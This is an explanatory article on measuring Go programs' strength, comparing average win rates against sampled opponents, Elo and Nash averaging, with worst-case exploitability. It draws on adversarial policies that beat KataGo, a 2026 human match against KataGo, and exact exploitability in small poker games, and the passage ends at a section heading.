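# Evaluating Go programs against sampled and adversarial opponents

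## Go programs and two ways to choose their opponents

Go is a board game in which two players each try to control more of the board than the other. Computer programs now appear to play it better than any human, judging by the usual test, which counts a program's wins over a large number of games. The result depends on the opponents, which are usually other programs, copies of the same program and human players, none of them chosen for their ability to beat this program in particular. A second kind of test searches for an opponent with that ability, and the two tests can give very different results for the same program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at a setting far above human strength by the usual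 test.

### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19 (361 points), and Black goes first. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along a line, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group, whatever its size, captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

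A group is protected by its eyes, which are empty points or small empty areas that it encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties outside, then play into the eye, which is now the last liberty, and capture everything. Two separate eyes make the group safe, because the opponent cannot fill both with one stone, and a stone placed in either has no liberties and is removed immediately. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if it cannot escape capture. A few groups live without two eyes, in standoffs where neither side can attack without loss. When two opposing groups are in contact and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured, so counting liberties correctly can decide a game.

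A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor reduce Go to ten short rules, and researchers usually test programs under rules based on these. Tromp and Taylor's rules use area scoring, in which a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths of empty points reach only their own stones.

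Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, a player can lose territory by passing too early. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 50 points that contains one hopeless white stone. Two people would agree that the stone is dead, remove it and give Black the corner. Tromp and Taylor allow such an agreement as a practical shortcut, but their core rules score the board as it stands. The 49 empty points then count for neither player, because they connect to both black and white stones, so Black has to capture the stone before passing. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo under these rules with one relaxation, in which the computer first removes enemy stones from regions that it can prove safe. A region is safe if its owner would keep it even if the other side made any number of moves in a row.

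Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually between 5.5 and 7.5. The half point prevents ties. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places an agreed number of handicap stones before White's first move. The customary maximum is nine stones, which is a very large head start.

### How Go became a test for reinforcement learning

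Go has short rules but a very large number of possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes about 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences of moves in Go and 10<sup>123</sup> in chess, too many for any computer to search in full. Chess programs searched some moves ahead and then scored the positions they reached. In Go, nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula, and the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

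Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that learned the scoring instead. One neural network learned to propose moves, first by imitating human moves in 30 million positions and then by reinforcement learning, in which it played games and strengthened the choices that led to wins. Another network learned to predict the winner from a position. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 international titles, 4-1.

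After that match, Go became a standard test of reinforcement learning. It suits this use because a computer can simulate the game exactly and the winner is always clear. DeepMind's next programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games but required a lot of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run would take about 41 years on a single Google TPU chip. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, would take 74 years on a single graphics processor (GPU). Wu's own program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of about 1.4 years on one GPU. Wu also published the code and the trained networks, so anyone can run KataGo, study it and attack it, as some later did.

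### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo works much like AlphaZero. A neural network takes in the position and produces several outputs, two of which matter in play. The policy network (strictly an output branch, or "head", of the shared network) gives each possible move a probability of being the right one. The value network, another head, estimates the chance of winning. The policy network can play by itself, without looking ahead, and Wang and colleagues estimated that the version they attacked played at about the level of a top-100 European player when used this way.

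Tree search adds the looking ahead. KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. For each addition, which Wu calls a playout, the search walks down from the current position and at every step takes the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

until it steps outside the tree. The network evaluates the new position there, and the position joins the tree. *V(c)* is the average estimate over all the positions examined so far beyond move *c*, *P(c)* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N(c)* counts the earlier playouts through it, and *N* is the total of those counts over all the moves available at that step. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has so far neglected. On the opponent's turns the search applies the same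 rule from the other side, with KataGo's own networks standing in for the opponent's judgement. When the playouts run out, KataGo plays the move that received the most of them, or occasionally a close rival. Researchers state the amount of search as visits per move, which for present purposes is the number of playouts.

More visits help search correct the networks' mistakes, but the networks' outputs determine where those visits go. For example, suppose a position has two candidate moves. The first has a policy probability of 0.6, and the positions beyond it average an estimated 0.9 chance of winning. The second has a probability of 0.01 and an estimated 0.3 chance of winning after a single playout. If both estimates are badly wrong and the second move is better, the search can discover this only by revisiting the second move. With these numbers, the formula sends another playout there after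 about 12,000 have gone down the first.

The networks learn from self-play, games in which the program plays both sides. Wu's main run began with random moves and played 4.2 million games in 19 days. Training adjusts the value network to predict the result of each game, and the policy network to predict the share of playouts that each move received in the search. The search usually chooses better moves than the policy network alone, so imitating it improves the policy, which then guides the next search better. Wu used a full search of 600 playouts, later up to 1,000, on only a quarter of the turns and trained on those. He used 100 to 200 playouts on the other turns, which left time for more games. To help the program discover unexpected moves, he also mixed some random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each full search.

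Each new version of KataGo then had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current version before it could take over the self-play. KataGo therefore played only against itself, both in training and in this test. AlphaGo's developers used slightly more varied training opponents, drawing each at random from the program's earlier versions to keep it from overfitting to the latest one. Neither arrangement includes an outside player. If no version of the program exploits a weakness, that weakness loses no games, and the training does nothing to correct it.

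### An average and a minimum

Fix the program and its settings, and write *w(o)* for the probability that it beats an opponent *o*. The first way to measure its strength is an average. Someone specifies a distribution over opponents, in which opponent *o* has the weight *D(o)*, and asks for the expected win rate

$$A = \sum_{o} D(o)\,w(o).$$

In practice, the tester has the program play a sample of games and tallies the results. A sampled opponent comes from an existing pool (copies of the program, other programs, human players) and is chosen without regard to the tested program's weaknesses. Elo ratings, which condense game results into one number per player, are also normally calculated from games against sampled opponents.

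The second way is a minimum. Someone specifies a set *S* of permitted opponents and asks for the lowest win rate against any of them:

$$M = \min_{o \in S} w(o).$$

An adversarial opponent, or adversary, is chosen or trained to beat one particular program, called its victim. *S* needs to be chosen carefully, because if it includes a perfect player, the minimum is close to zero for every program and can't be used to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues allowed their adversaries only to place stones or pass, as any player may. They also tracked the computing time each adversary used, to exclude the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than the victim or letting it search deeper.

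The minimum cannot be higher than the average if the average is taken over opponents in *S*, but the average otherwise constrains the minimum very little. A program with an expected win rate of 98.9% loses 1.1% of its games, and a single opponent with a weight of 1.1% could account for all of those losses by winning every time.

A Go program's average results can be a poor guide to its worst case, even though its ordinary opponents are trying to win. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected the two to be closer in a game, which is adversarial by nature, than in an image-recognition test, which has no opponent. But a professional playing against KataGo tries to play good Go, while an adversary looks for any way to beat KataGo in particular. The adversary can win with terrible moves if KataGo's replies are worse.

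### An exploit that few opponents know

Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who know a certain exploit. The 3% is roughly what KataGo managed against the adversary of Wang and colleagues, while the 99% is an invented round figure. If a share *q* of the opponents know the exploit, the expected win rate is

$$0.99(1-q) + 0.03q = 0.99 - 0.96q.$$

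| Share *q* who know the exploit | Win rate | Expected losses in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 11 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 10% | 89.4% | 106 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 490 |

At *q* = 0.1%, a test of 1,000 games, each against a freshly drawn opponent, will almost certainly miss the exploit. In 37% of such tests, no opponent knows it. On average, one opponent does, which adds about one loss to the ten expected anyway. Chance alone typically changes the number of losses by about three from one test to the next. The tester would need some 43,000 games for the gap between win rates of 99% and 98.9% to reach two standard errors, and would have to know beforehand that 99% was the right baseline. But the weakness is obvious in games against an opponent who knows the exploit, so a tester who knew which opponent to play again could confirm it in ten games.

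If someone then publishes the exploit and half of the opponents learn it, the measured win rate drops from 98.9% to 51%. The program's network and search are the same as before; only the distribution of opponents has changed. The minimum win rate stays at 3%, because the set of opponents it is taken over already included the exploiters. A win rate against sampled opponents should therefore be reported with the date it was measured.

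KataGo's history is similar. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program as a sparring partner and analyst since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses that the adversaries later found. In those years *q* was practically zero, so a win rate from public play would have been an accurate average over people who did not know about the weaknesses. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

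## How ratings are made from sampled opponents, and what they assume

Win rates alone are not enough to compare two programs that have played different opponents. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, address this by giving each player a number and predicting the result of any game from the difference between the two players' numbers. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that they are widely used beyond board games, for instance to rank language models on the Chatbot Arena website. A rating depends on which opponents were sampled, and it also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

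### From game results to a rating

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the standard formula. If players *i* and *j* have ratings *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}.$$

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
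| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

The conversion also works in reverse, from game results to a rating gap. The program ELF OpenGo won 980 of 998 games against Leela Zero, another open-source program. The paper *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) puts the gap at about 700 points.

After each game, a player's rating rises or falls by a constant, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the prediction. With a constant of 32, beating an equal earns 16 points and beating someone 400 points weaker earns about 3. Over many games, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Because only the totals have to match, a player can do far better than predicted against one opponent and far worse against another, and the rating won't change if the two errors cancel.

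Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A program's rating can therefore be compared with human ratings only if games connect the program to rated people, directly or through other programs.

### Placing KataGo on the human scale

Wang and colleagues compared their victim, the network they attacked, with the professionals on goratings.org, a website that rates top players. They did this through a chain of comparisons from ELF OpenGo, which had a record against professionals, to the strongest network in Wu's original KataGo paper ("the older network" below), and then to the victim.

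| Player | Evidence | Rating | Where the step assumes transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF prototype, 80,000 visits | Won 20-0 against four professionals; Wang and colleagues assume a win rate of at least 90% against the best human, rated 3845 | 4245+ | Results against four people stand in for results against all |
| ELF final version, 80,000 visits | About 150 points stronger than the prototype | 4395+ | A gain against programs counts as an equal gain against people |
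| Older KataGo network, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF at 1,600 visits | 4395+ | As above; the order must also hold with 50 times the search |
| Older network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker than at 80,000, by extrapolation from games among KataGo networks | 3561+ | A gap between KataGo networks counts as an equal gap against people |
| Attacked network, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the older network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points | about 2738 | Not in the match itself, but in carrying its result over to the human scale |
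| Attacked network, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger than with no search | about 4500 | As for the older network at 1,600 visits |

Without search, the network would be rated 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits it would be rated about 3063, within the world's top 500, and beyond 128 visits it would be superhuman. Wang and colleagues state that the analysis depends critically on transitivity at high levels of play.

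A direct match could hardly replace the chain, because the weaker player would win too rarely to measure the gap well. The attacked network without search is 1,657 points behind ELF at 80,000 visits, so by the formula it would win about one game in 14,000. Even the 27 wins in 3,200 games leave an uncertainty of about 70 points either way.

The starting point is weaker than the later matches between programs. In 2018 ELF's developers had a prototype play five games against each of four professionals, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. ELF used one GPU and about 50 seconds a move, and the professionals had no time limit. During some of the games, ELF's estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses such as misreading ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. The professionals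 gained an advantage at those moments but could not keep it. ELF won all 20 games, so the final score does not reflect these weaknesses.

A perfect score in 20 games is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true win rate as low as 83%. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 277 points over these four players, rather than 400 points over the best player of 2022. In their slides, Zitnick, Gong and colleagues list the four at 3590, 3570, 3481 and 3466, an average of 3527. If these ratings are on the same scale, a cautious figure for ELF is about 3,800, roughly 440 points below the one in the chain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics do not fully justify their assumption, but add that the opponents' high rankings help.

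If the starting point were 440 points lower, KataGo with 512 visits would still be rated about 4,060, above the best human. The extrapolation over visits could also make the estimate too high. It assumes about 150 points per doubling of search, while Tian and colleagues measured about 200 for ELF. At ELF's rate, the estimate would fall by nearly 300 more points, making KataGo with 512 visits slightly weaker than the best human. But the adversary also won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, three doublings higher, where KataGo would still be well ahead of any person even with both reductions. The estimate could also be too low, because the chain counts KataGo's lead over ELF as zero, while Wu measured leads of 81 and 96 points in two 400-game matches, each give or take about 36.

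Wang and colleagues checked the estimate for play without search in two other ways. DeepMind had rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search at 3,055, close to the rating of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, though on a slightly different scale. On KGS, an online Go server, three KataGo bots without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, near several of Europe's leading players. But people concentrate less on KGS than in tournaments, and some may get help from an AI. People can also play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy. Wang and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, made easier because anyone can inspect KataGo's code and network. A rating from a public server can therefore reflect an unknown amount of adversarial play.

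If transitivity held everywhere, the adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above the program it played. Its rating would then be above 5,100, even though amateurs beat it.

### Why one number cannot represent a cycle

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case in which Elo fails. Each of the three choices wins one pairing and loses another, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing even though each result is certain. No other ratings would predict all three results correctly, because rock would have to rate above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock.

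Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition for Elo to work. Write *p<sub>ij</sub>* for the true probability that *i* beats *j*. Taken by itself, this pairing implies a rating gap of

$$g_{ij}=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) converted to Elo points. Ratings that reproduce all the win rates exist only if *g<sub>ij</sub>* + *g<sub>jk</sub>* + *g<sub>ki</sub>* = 0 for every three players, so that the gaps cancel on the way round from *i* to *j* to *k* and back. The condition can fail without any cycle, for instance if A beats C more often than the other two results would suggest. In a full cycle all three gaps have the same sign, so they cannot cancel.

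Go programs had formed such a cycle years before anyone attacked KataGo. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. In two of the three pairings among Zen and two of the AlphaGo versions, the lower-rated program won more often.

| Pairing (win rate of the first player) | Actual | Elo | Elo with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
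| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each player two more numbers, *a* and *b*, and adds *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>* − *a<sub>j</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* to the rating gap. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can represent a cycle. But the extra numbers must be fitted to game results, so they cannot describe an opponent that has not yet played.

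The mix of players in the pool can also distort ordinary Elo ratings. If rock, paper and scissors are players who each win their favourable pairing 99% of the time, and all pairs play equally often, their ratings are equal. If a second scissors player joins, rock gets more easy wins and paper gets more losses, so the fitted ratings put rock about 180 points above paper. The formula then predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, although paper actually wins 99%. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) gives this effect as a reason not to rely on Elo alone when comparing trained agents.

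### Nash averaging and its pool

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of duplicate players. The method starts with a table **A** of log-odds for every pairing in the pool. Two imaginary managers each choose a mixture, which assigns a probability to every player. A manager's payoff is the average log-odds of their mixture against the rival's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing their own mixture. Several equilibria may exist, so the method selects the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, **p**\*. Each player's score is its average log-odds against that mixture, **A** **p**\*.

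With the three players above, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. When a second scissors player joins, the two scissors players get one sixth each, rock and paper keep their thirds, and all four score zero, so the duplicate has no effect. If one player beats all the others, the equilibrium gives that player a probability of one, and the method measures everyone else against it.

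Tian and colleagues applied Nash averaging to successive versions of ELF. The usual measure of progress, which they call self-play Elo, compares each version only with the one before and adds up the gaps. They call it inflated because a new version gains points for beating its predecessor even if it now loses to older versions, and because comparing versions at shorter intervals raises the total. Nash averaging, which used a tournament among all the sampled versions, showed a decline between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps that did not appear in self-play Elo. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* applied Nash averaging to ten teams of trained agents and found that three received weight because none of them dominated the other two.

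One drawback of the method is that the mixture can change sharply when the data barely change. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny shift in the odds moves the mixture from an even split between two players to all the weight on one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also objects that the equilibrium may assess agents on only a few tasks when far more data are available.

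For worst-case testing, the main limitation is that the method can only give weight to players in the pool, so someone has to find the adversary first. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the results are only as good as the data. In a pool of KataGo, weaker programs and people who play ordinary Go, KataGo beats everyone else, and the equilibrium puts all its weight on KataGo. If the pool consists of KataGo, the adversary and an amateur who beats the adversary, the three form a cycle and tie with ratings of zero.

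### Reasons to expect robustness

Before these attacks, two reasonable arguments suggested that a program as strong as KataGo should have few serious weaknesses. One rests on a theorem about fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play. In each round, every player chooses a best response to the average of the other side's play so far. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. In Go, with alternating colours and no ties, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it.

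The averaging is essential. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always responds to the latest opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never improves. A player who responds to the average of all past play also keeps switching, but the proportions of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, a mix nobody can beat in the long run.

Unlike fictitious play, KataGo trains against its current self rather than an average of its whole history, and it never computes a best response, which would require considering every possible strategy. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, but the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained on about 57 million games. The theorem applies in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a network whose training stops well before then.

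Self-play probably removes the exploits that are easy to find, as Wang and colleagues expected. A program that finds a winning trick against itself will learn to use it and then to counter it. This can be slow. Tian and colleagues found that ELF learned ladders late and never fully mastered them, although no professional in the match could beat it.

The other argument comes from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that the games people like to play become more transitive as skill increases. If all the strategies for a game are arranged by overall strength, and the width at each height shows how many beat each other in cycles, the shape resembles a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. In the middle, many styles of play counter one another. Towards the top, style matters less and the better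 player usually wins. If KataGo is near the top, few opponents of similar strength should be able to beat it by style alone.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is extremely wide by constructing a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> Go strategies, each of which beats the next. The two players first fill separate halves of the board, with 180 points each. Each player places stones in an order that encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. No stones have died by then, and either side can still win or lose. Both players then consult a table that lists which of any two identity numbers should win, and the player with the losing number resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so it can contain a cycle through all the identity numbers.

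Czarnecki and colleagues say that no one would play Go like this. They base their claim about the narrow top on experiments instead. For most of their games, they created about 1,000 players from ordinary search programs, varying the search depth and random seed and including some designed to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture, removed the players in it as a first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster indicates a lot of cycling at that level. In Go, as in the other games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends. The Go experiment used a 3-by-3 board, and even there the strongest cluster contained more than one player.

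Records of human games show the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycling between 1300 and 1700 Elo, well below master level. *JiangJun* (2023) finds a spinning top in xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform. These samples of real play are much larger, but they come from people trying to play well against whoever they meet.

The evidence for a narrow top in all this work comes from sampled strategies, but an attacker needs only one exception. Wang and colleagues' adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, so a sample of strong players would never have included it. In the strictest version of the model, strategies are sorted into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Since KataGo, the amateur and the adversary form a cycle, all three would have to share a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge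 that real games are less tidy, and their clusters require only that a stronger cluster does at least as well as a weaker one when each plays its best mixture. The spinning top may still describe most games between most players, but it doesn't guarantee that KataGo will beat every opponent that loses to amateurs.

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that self-play can fail. In their simulations of learning with sampled players, small populations cycled in every game except a purely transitive one, and in most games only populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies. They argue that a program with good search and a suitable network starts at a high skill level, where a smaller population is enough. They also warn that training can produce highly exploitable strategies, and that cycles may affect programs more than people.

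### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2-1 in a match in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Shin is the world's top-ranked player and one of the four professionals who lost 5-0 to ELF. Son, a reporter for the Korea JoongAng Daily, quotes him as saying he chose two stones because people cannot beat AI in an even game and three stones would have made him the favourite.

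The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) describes the conditions in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with 20 seconds for each move, and it could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. He could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could calculate about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these variations are visits, KataGo searched about a third as much per move as ELF had in 2018, and far more than the 512 visits that Wang and colleagues rated at 4500. Neither the Yangcheng Evening News nor The Korea Times identifies the network, so the result is not evidence for or against any particular version of KataGo.

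| Game | Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

Two wins in three games are weak evidence of Shin's long-run win rate, even with the handicap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%, or from about 390 Elo points below KataGo to 830 above. A player who wins one game in four would win a three-game match about one time in six. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin had never won a practice game against AI with two stones and had needed three to have a chance. After the match, he told reporters he could not confidently say he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

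The AI estimates shown during the broadcasts gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the first move, but he lost the first game. The value network behind such an estimate learned from self-play, so the figure is more informative about a game between two players of KataGo's strength than about Shin against KataGo. The match also can't be used to estimate his chances without a handicap. The ratings above would still put those chances at only about 2% against KataGo at 512 visits.

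Observers describe Shin Jin-seo winning with ordinary, very good Go. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that in the second game, he steered into a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and left KataGo less room for complications. He later cut a large white group in two and won the resulting fight. In the third game, he concentrated on territory, and the AI estimate of his chances never fell below 95%. These accounts do not mention him capturing a ring-shaped group or inducing KataGo to pass too early, the two tricks that Wang and colleagues' adversaries used.

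Shin was still not a purely sampled opponent, because he had prepared for KataGo in particular. The Korea Times reports that he spent months studying it before the match. His declared plan was to avoid fighting and protect the 18 points. In the first game, KataGo answered with an unusual early move that Shin thought lost it about a point, but he told Son that the move made a month of his preparation useless.

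## Measuring the worst case

Shin could spend months preparing because he knew which program he would face. Game theorists call the ideal result of such preparation a best response, the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. Its score is an exact measure of a program's worst case. A computer can calculate a best response in small games, but in Go researchers can only look for opponents that come close to one.

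### Best response, value and exploitability

Take a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and write *u(o, x)* for the average score of an opponent *o* against a fixed player *x*. A best response to *x* is an opponent that makes this score as high as possible. The natural yardstick for that score is what a player can guarantee against perfect play, which is the minimax value of the game:

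$$v=\max_{o}\min_{x}u(o,x)=\min_{x}\max_{o}u(o,x).$$

Both sides may randomise their choices. Exploitability is how much more than this a best response wins:

$$E(x)=\max_{o}u(o,x)-v.$$

It is zero for a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and positive for everyone else.

If a win in Go counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is zero. An opponent that wins a share *W* of its games scores 2*W* − 1 on average. If the permitted opponents include every possible strategy, the exploitability is *E* = 1 − 2*M*, where *M* is the minimum win rate from the first section.

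Exploitability can be worked out by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the combined probabilities for the opponents in the pool are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The player wins 40% of the games, mostly with rock against scissors, and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 a game. An opponent who always plays paper beats this player half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the player loses an average of 0.25 a game. An opponent who always plays rock would break even, and one who always plays scissors would lose 0.25. Any mixture of the three scores a weighted average of their scores, so paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

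| Player (rock, paper, scissors) | Score against the pool | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.40 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the two measures rank the players in opposite orders. Always playing rock is the best strategy against this pool, but also the easiest to exploit. Always playing paper is the best response to the player in the example, but it loses every game to scissors, much as KataGo's adversary loses to amateurs.

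### A bound in one direction

No opponent scores more than a best response. Every opponent *o* that someone actually finds therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability:

$$E(x)\ge u(o,x)-v.$$

The adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. The limited number of games leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02. Only a stronger attacker could raise this bound.

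A failed attack doesn't put an upper bound on a program's exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who tried only rock and scissors would at best break even on average, although the player's exploitability is 0.25. Trying paper as well would give the exact value, because there are only three options to check. Nobody can check every strategy in Go, so an upper bound there needs an argument that covers all of them. Repeated failures make an easy exploit less likely, but how much less depends on what the attackers tried.

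Some partial successes are also uninformative in this strict sense. For example, an attacker that wins 40% of its games adds no information because it scores −0.2, and exploitability cannot be negative.

### Exact values in small games

A computer can calculate exploitability in a small game by working backward from the end through every position and recording the best reply to the fixed player at each one. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, did this for two miniature versions of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, and for Liar's dice, a bluffing game. They had a language model write and revise search programs for many different games, and kept the revisions that scored well in play. Exploitability was not a goal of this process, so it serves as an independent check.

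For ordinary evaluation, Li and colleagues ran tournaments against 15 established search algorithms. On the 50 games used in development, their search method was rated 509, compared with 504 for PUCT, the standard search rule that KataGo also uses. The rating scale places all the contestants in a narrow band, so the ranking within each game is easier to interpret than the ratings. The new method ranked above PUCT in 65% of those games and in 62% of 19 games not used in development.

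The new search method also lowered exploitability in all three small games. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than PUCT was with 1,000. But one of the language model's additions made the worst case worse. It guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from their actions so far.

| Program | Exploitability in Leduc poker | Exploitability in Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|
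| New search, with the new move suggestions and position estimates | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with the new guesses about hidden cards or dice | 1.207 | 0.570 |

Li and colleagues attribute the increase to deception. An opponent who knows how the program draws its conclusions can act to mislead it, while an opponent from a fixed pool has no particular reason to. Their tournaments could easily have missed the problem because all 16 contestants in the 19 new games used the same game-specific components, so a flaw in a shared component would not necessarily change the ranking. But the evidence for the flaw comes from very small games and does not show how much it matters in larger ones.

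Even an exact exploitability value may not show which of two players is harder to exploit in practice. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) compares two players of Leduc poker. One folds every hand and has an exploitability of 1.00. The other comes from seven rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium, and has an exploitability of 1.01. Yet when Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against each of them, the CFR+ player was harder to exploit, as one would expect from its more complicated play. Assuming that both papers count in chips per hand, as their definitions suggest, the two programs in the table above also have values close to that of the player who always folds, but nobody would conclude that they play as badly.

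### Exploitability in Go

Timbers and colleagues note that researchers have calculated exact exploitability for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. They put Go at about 10<sup>170</sup>. A computer that could process all of limit hold'em in one second would need 10<sup>156</sup> seconds for Go. Go is finite, so the calculation is possible in principle, but nobody will ever carry it out.

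Exact exploitability would also be of little use. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one line of play with each colour, where it makes a mistake and loses. If it always chooses the same move in the same position, a best response can follow the losing line and win every game. The program's exploitability is then 1, the same as that of a program that resigns on its first move. Randomizing its moves would lower the stronger program's exploitability only if it sometimes led away from all the losing lines. Since no existing program plays perfect Go, nearly all of them would probably have an exploitability at or close to 1.

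What separates the two programs is how hard they are to beat. Anyone can beat the one that resigns. Suppose that beating the other requires 100 exact moves, with about 250 legal choices for each. An attacker who moved at random would find the line about once in 10<sup>240</sup> games. The useful quantity is therefore the highest win rate that an attacker achieves with a given budget and a given kind of access,

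$$W(\text{budget},\ \text{access}).$$

For the program that resigns, *W* is 100% even when the attacker has no budget. For the nearly perfect program, *W* stays low until the attacker has an enormous budget or some way of knowing where to look.

The budget covers both the computation used to find or train the opponent and the computation the opponent uses during a game. Access ranges from playing ordinary games against the program to reading all of its network's weights. Wang and colleagues let their attackers run the victim's network on any position but not see its weights, which is called gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. The researchers also assumed that the victim does not change, which is usually true once developers have finished training a program and released it.

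A high *W* on a small budget could also come from a new, more efficient way of learning Go. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack, even if it were valuable. They therefore look for a cycle like the one among KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, which is evidence that the attacker wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than simply being the better player.

### Training an approximate best response

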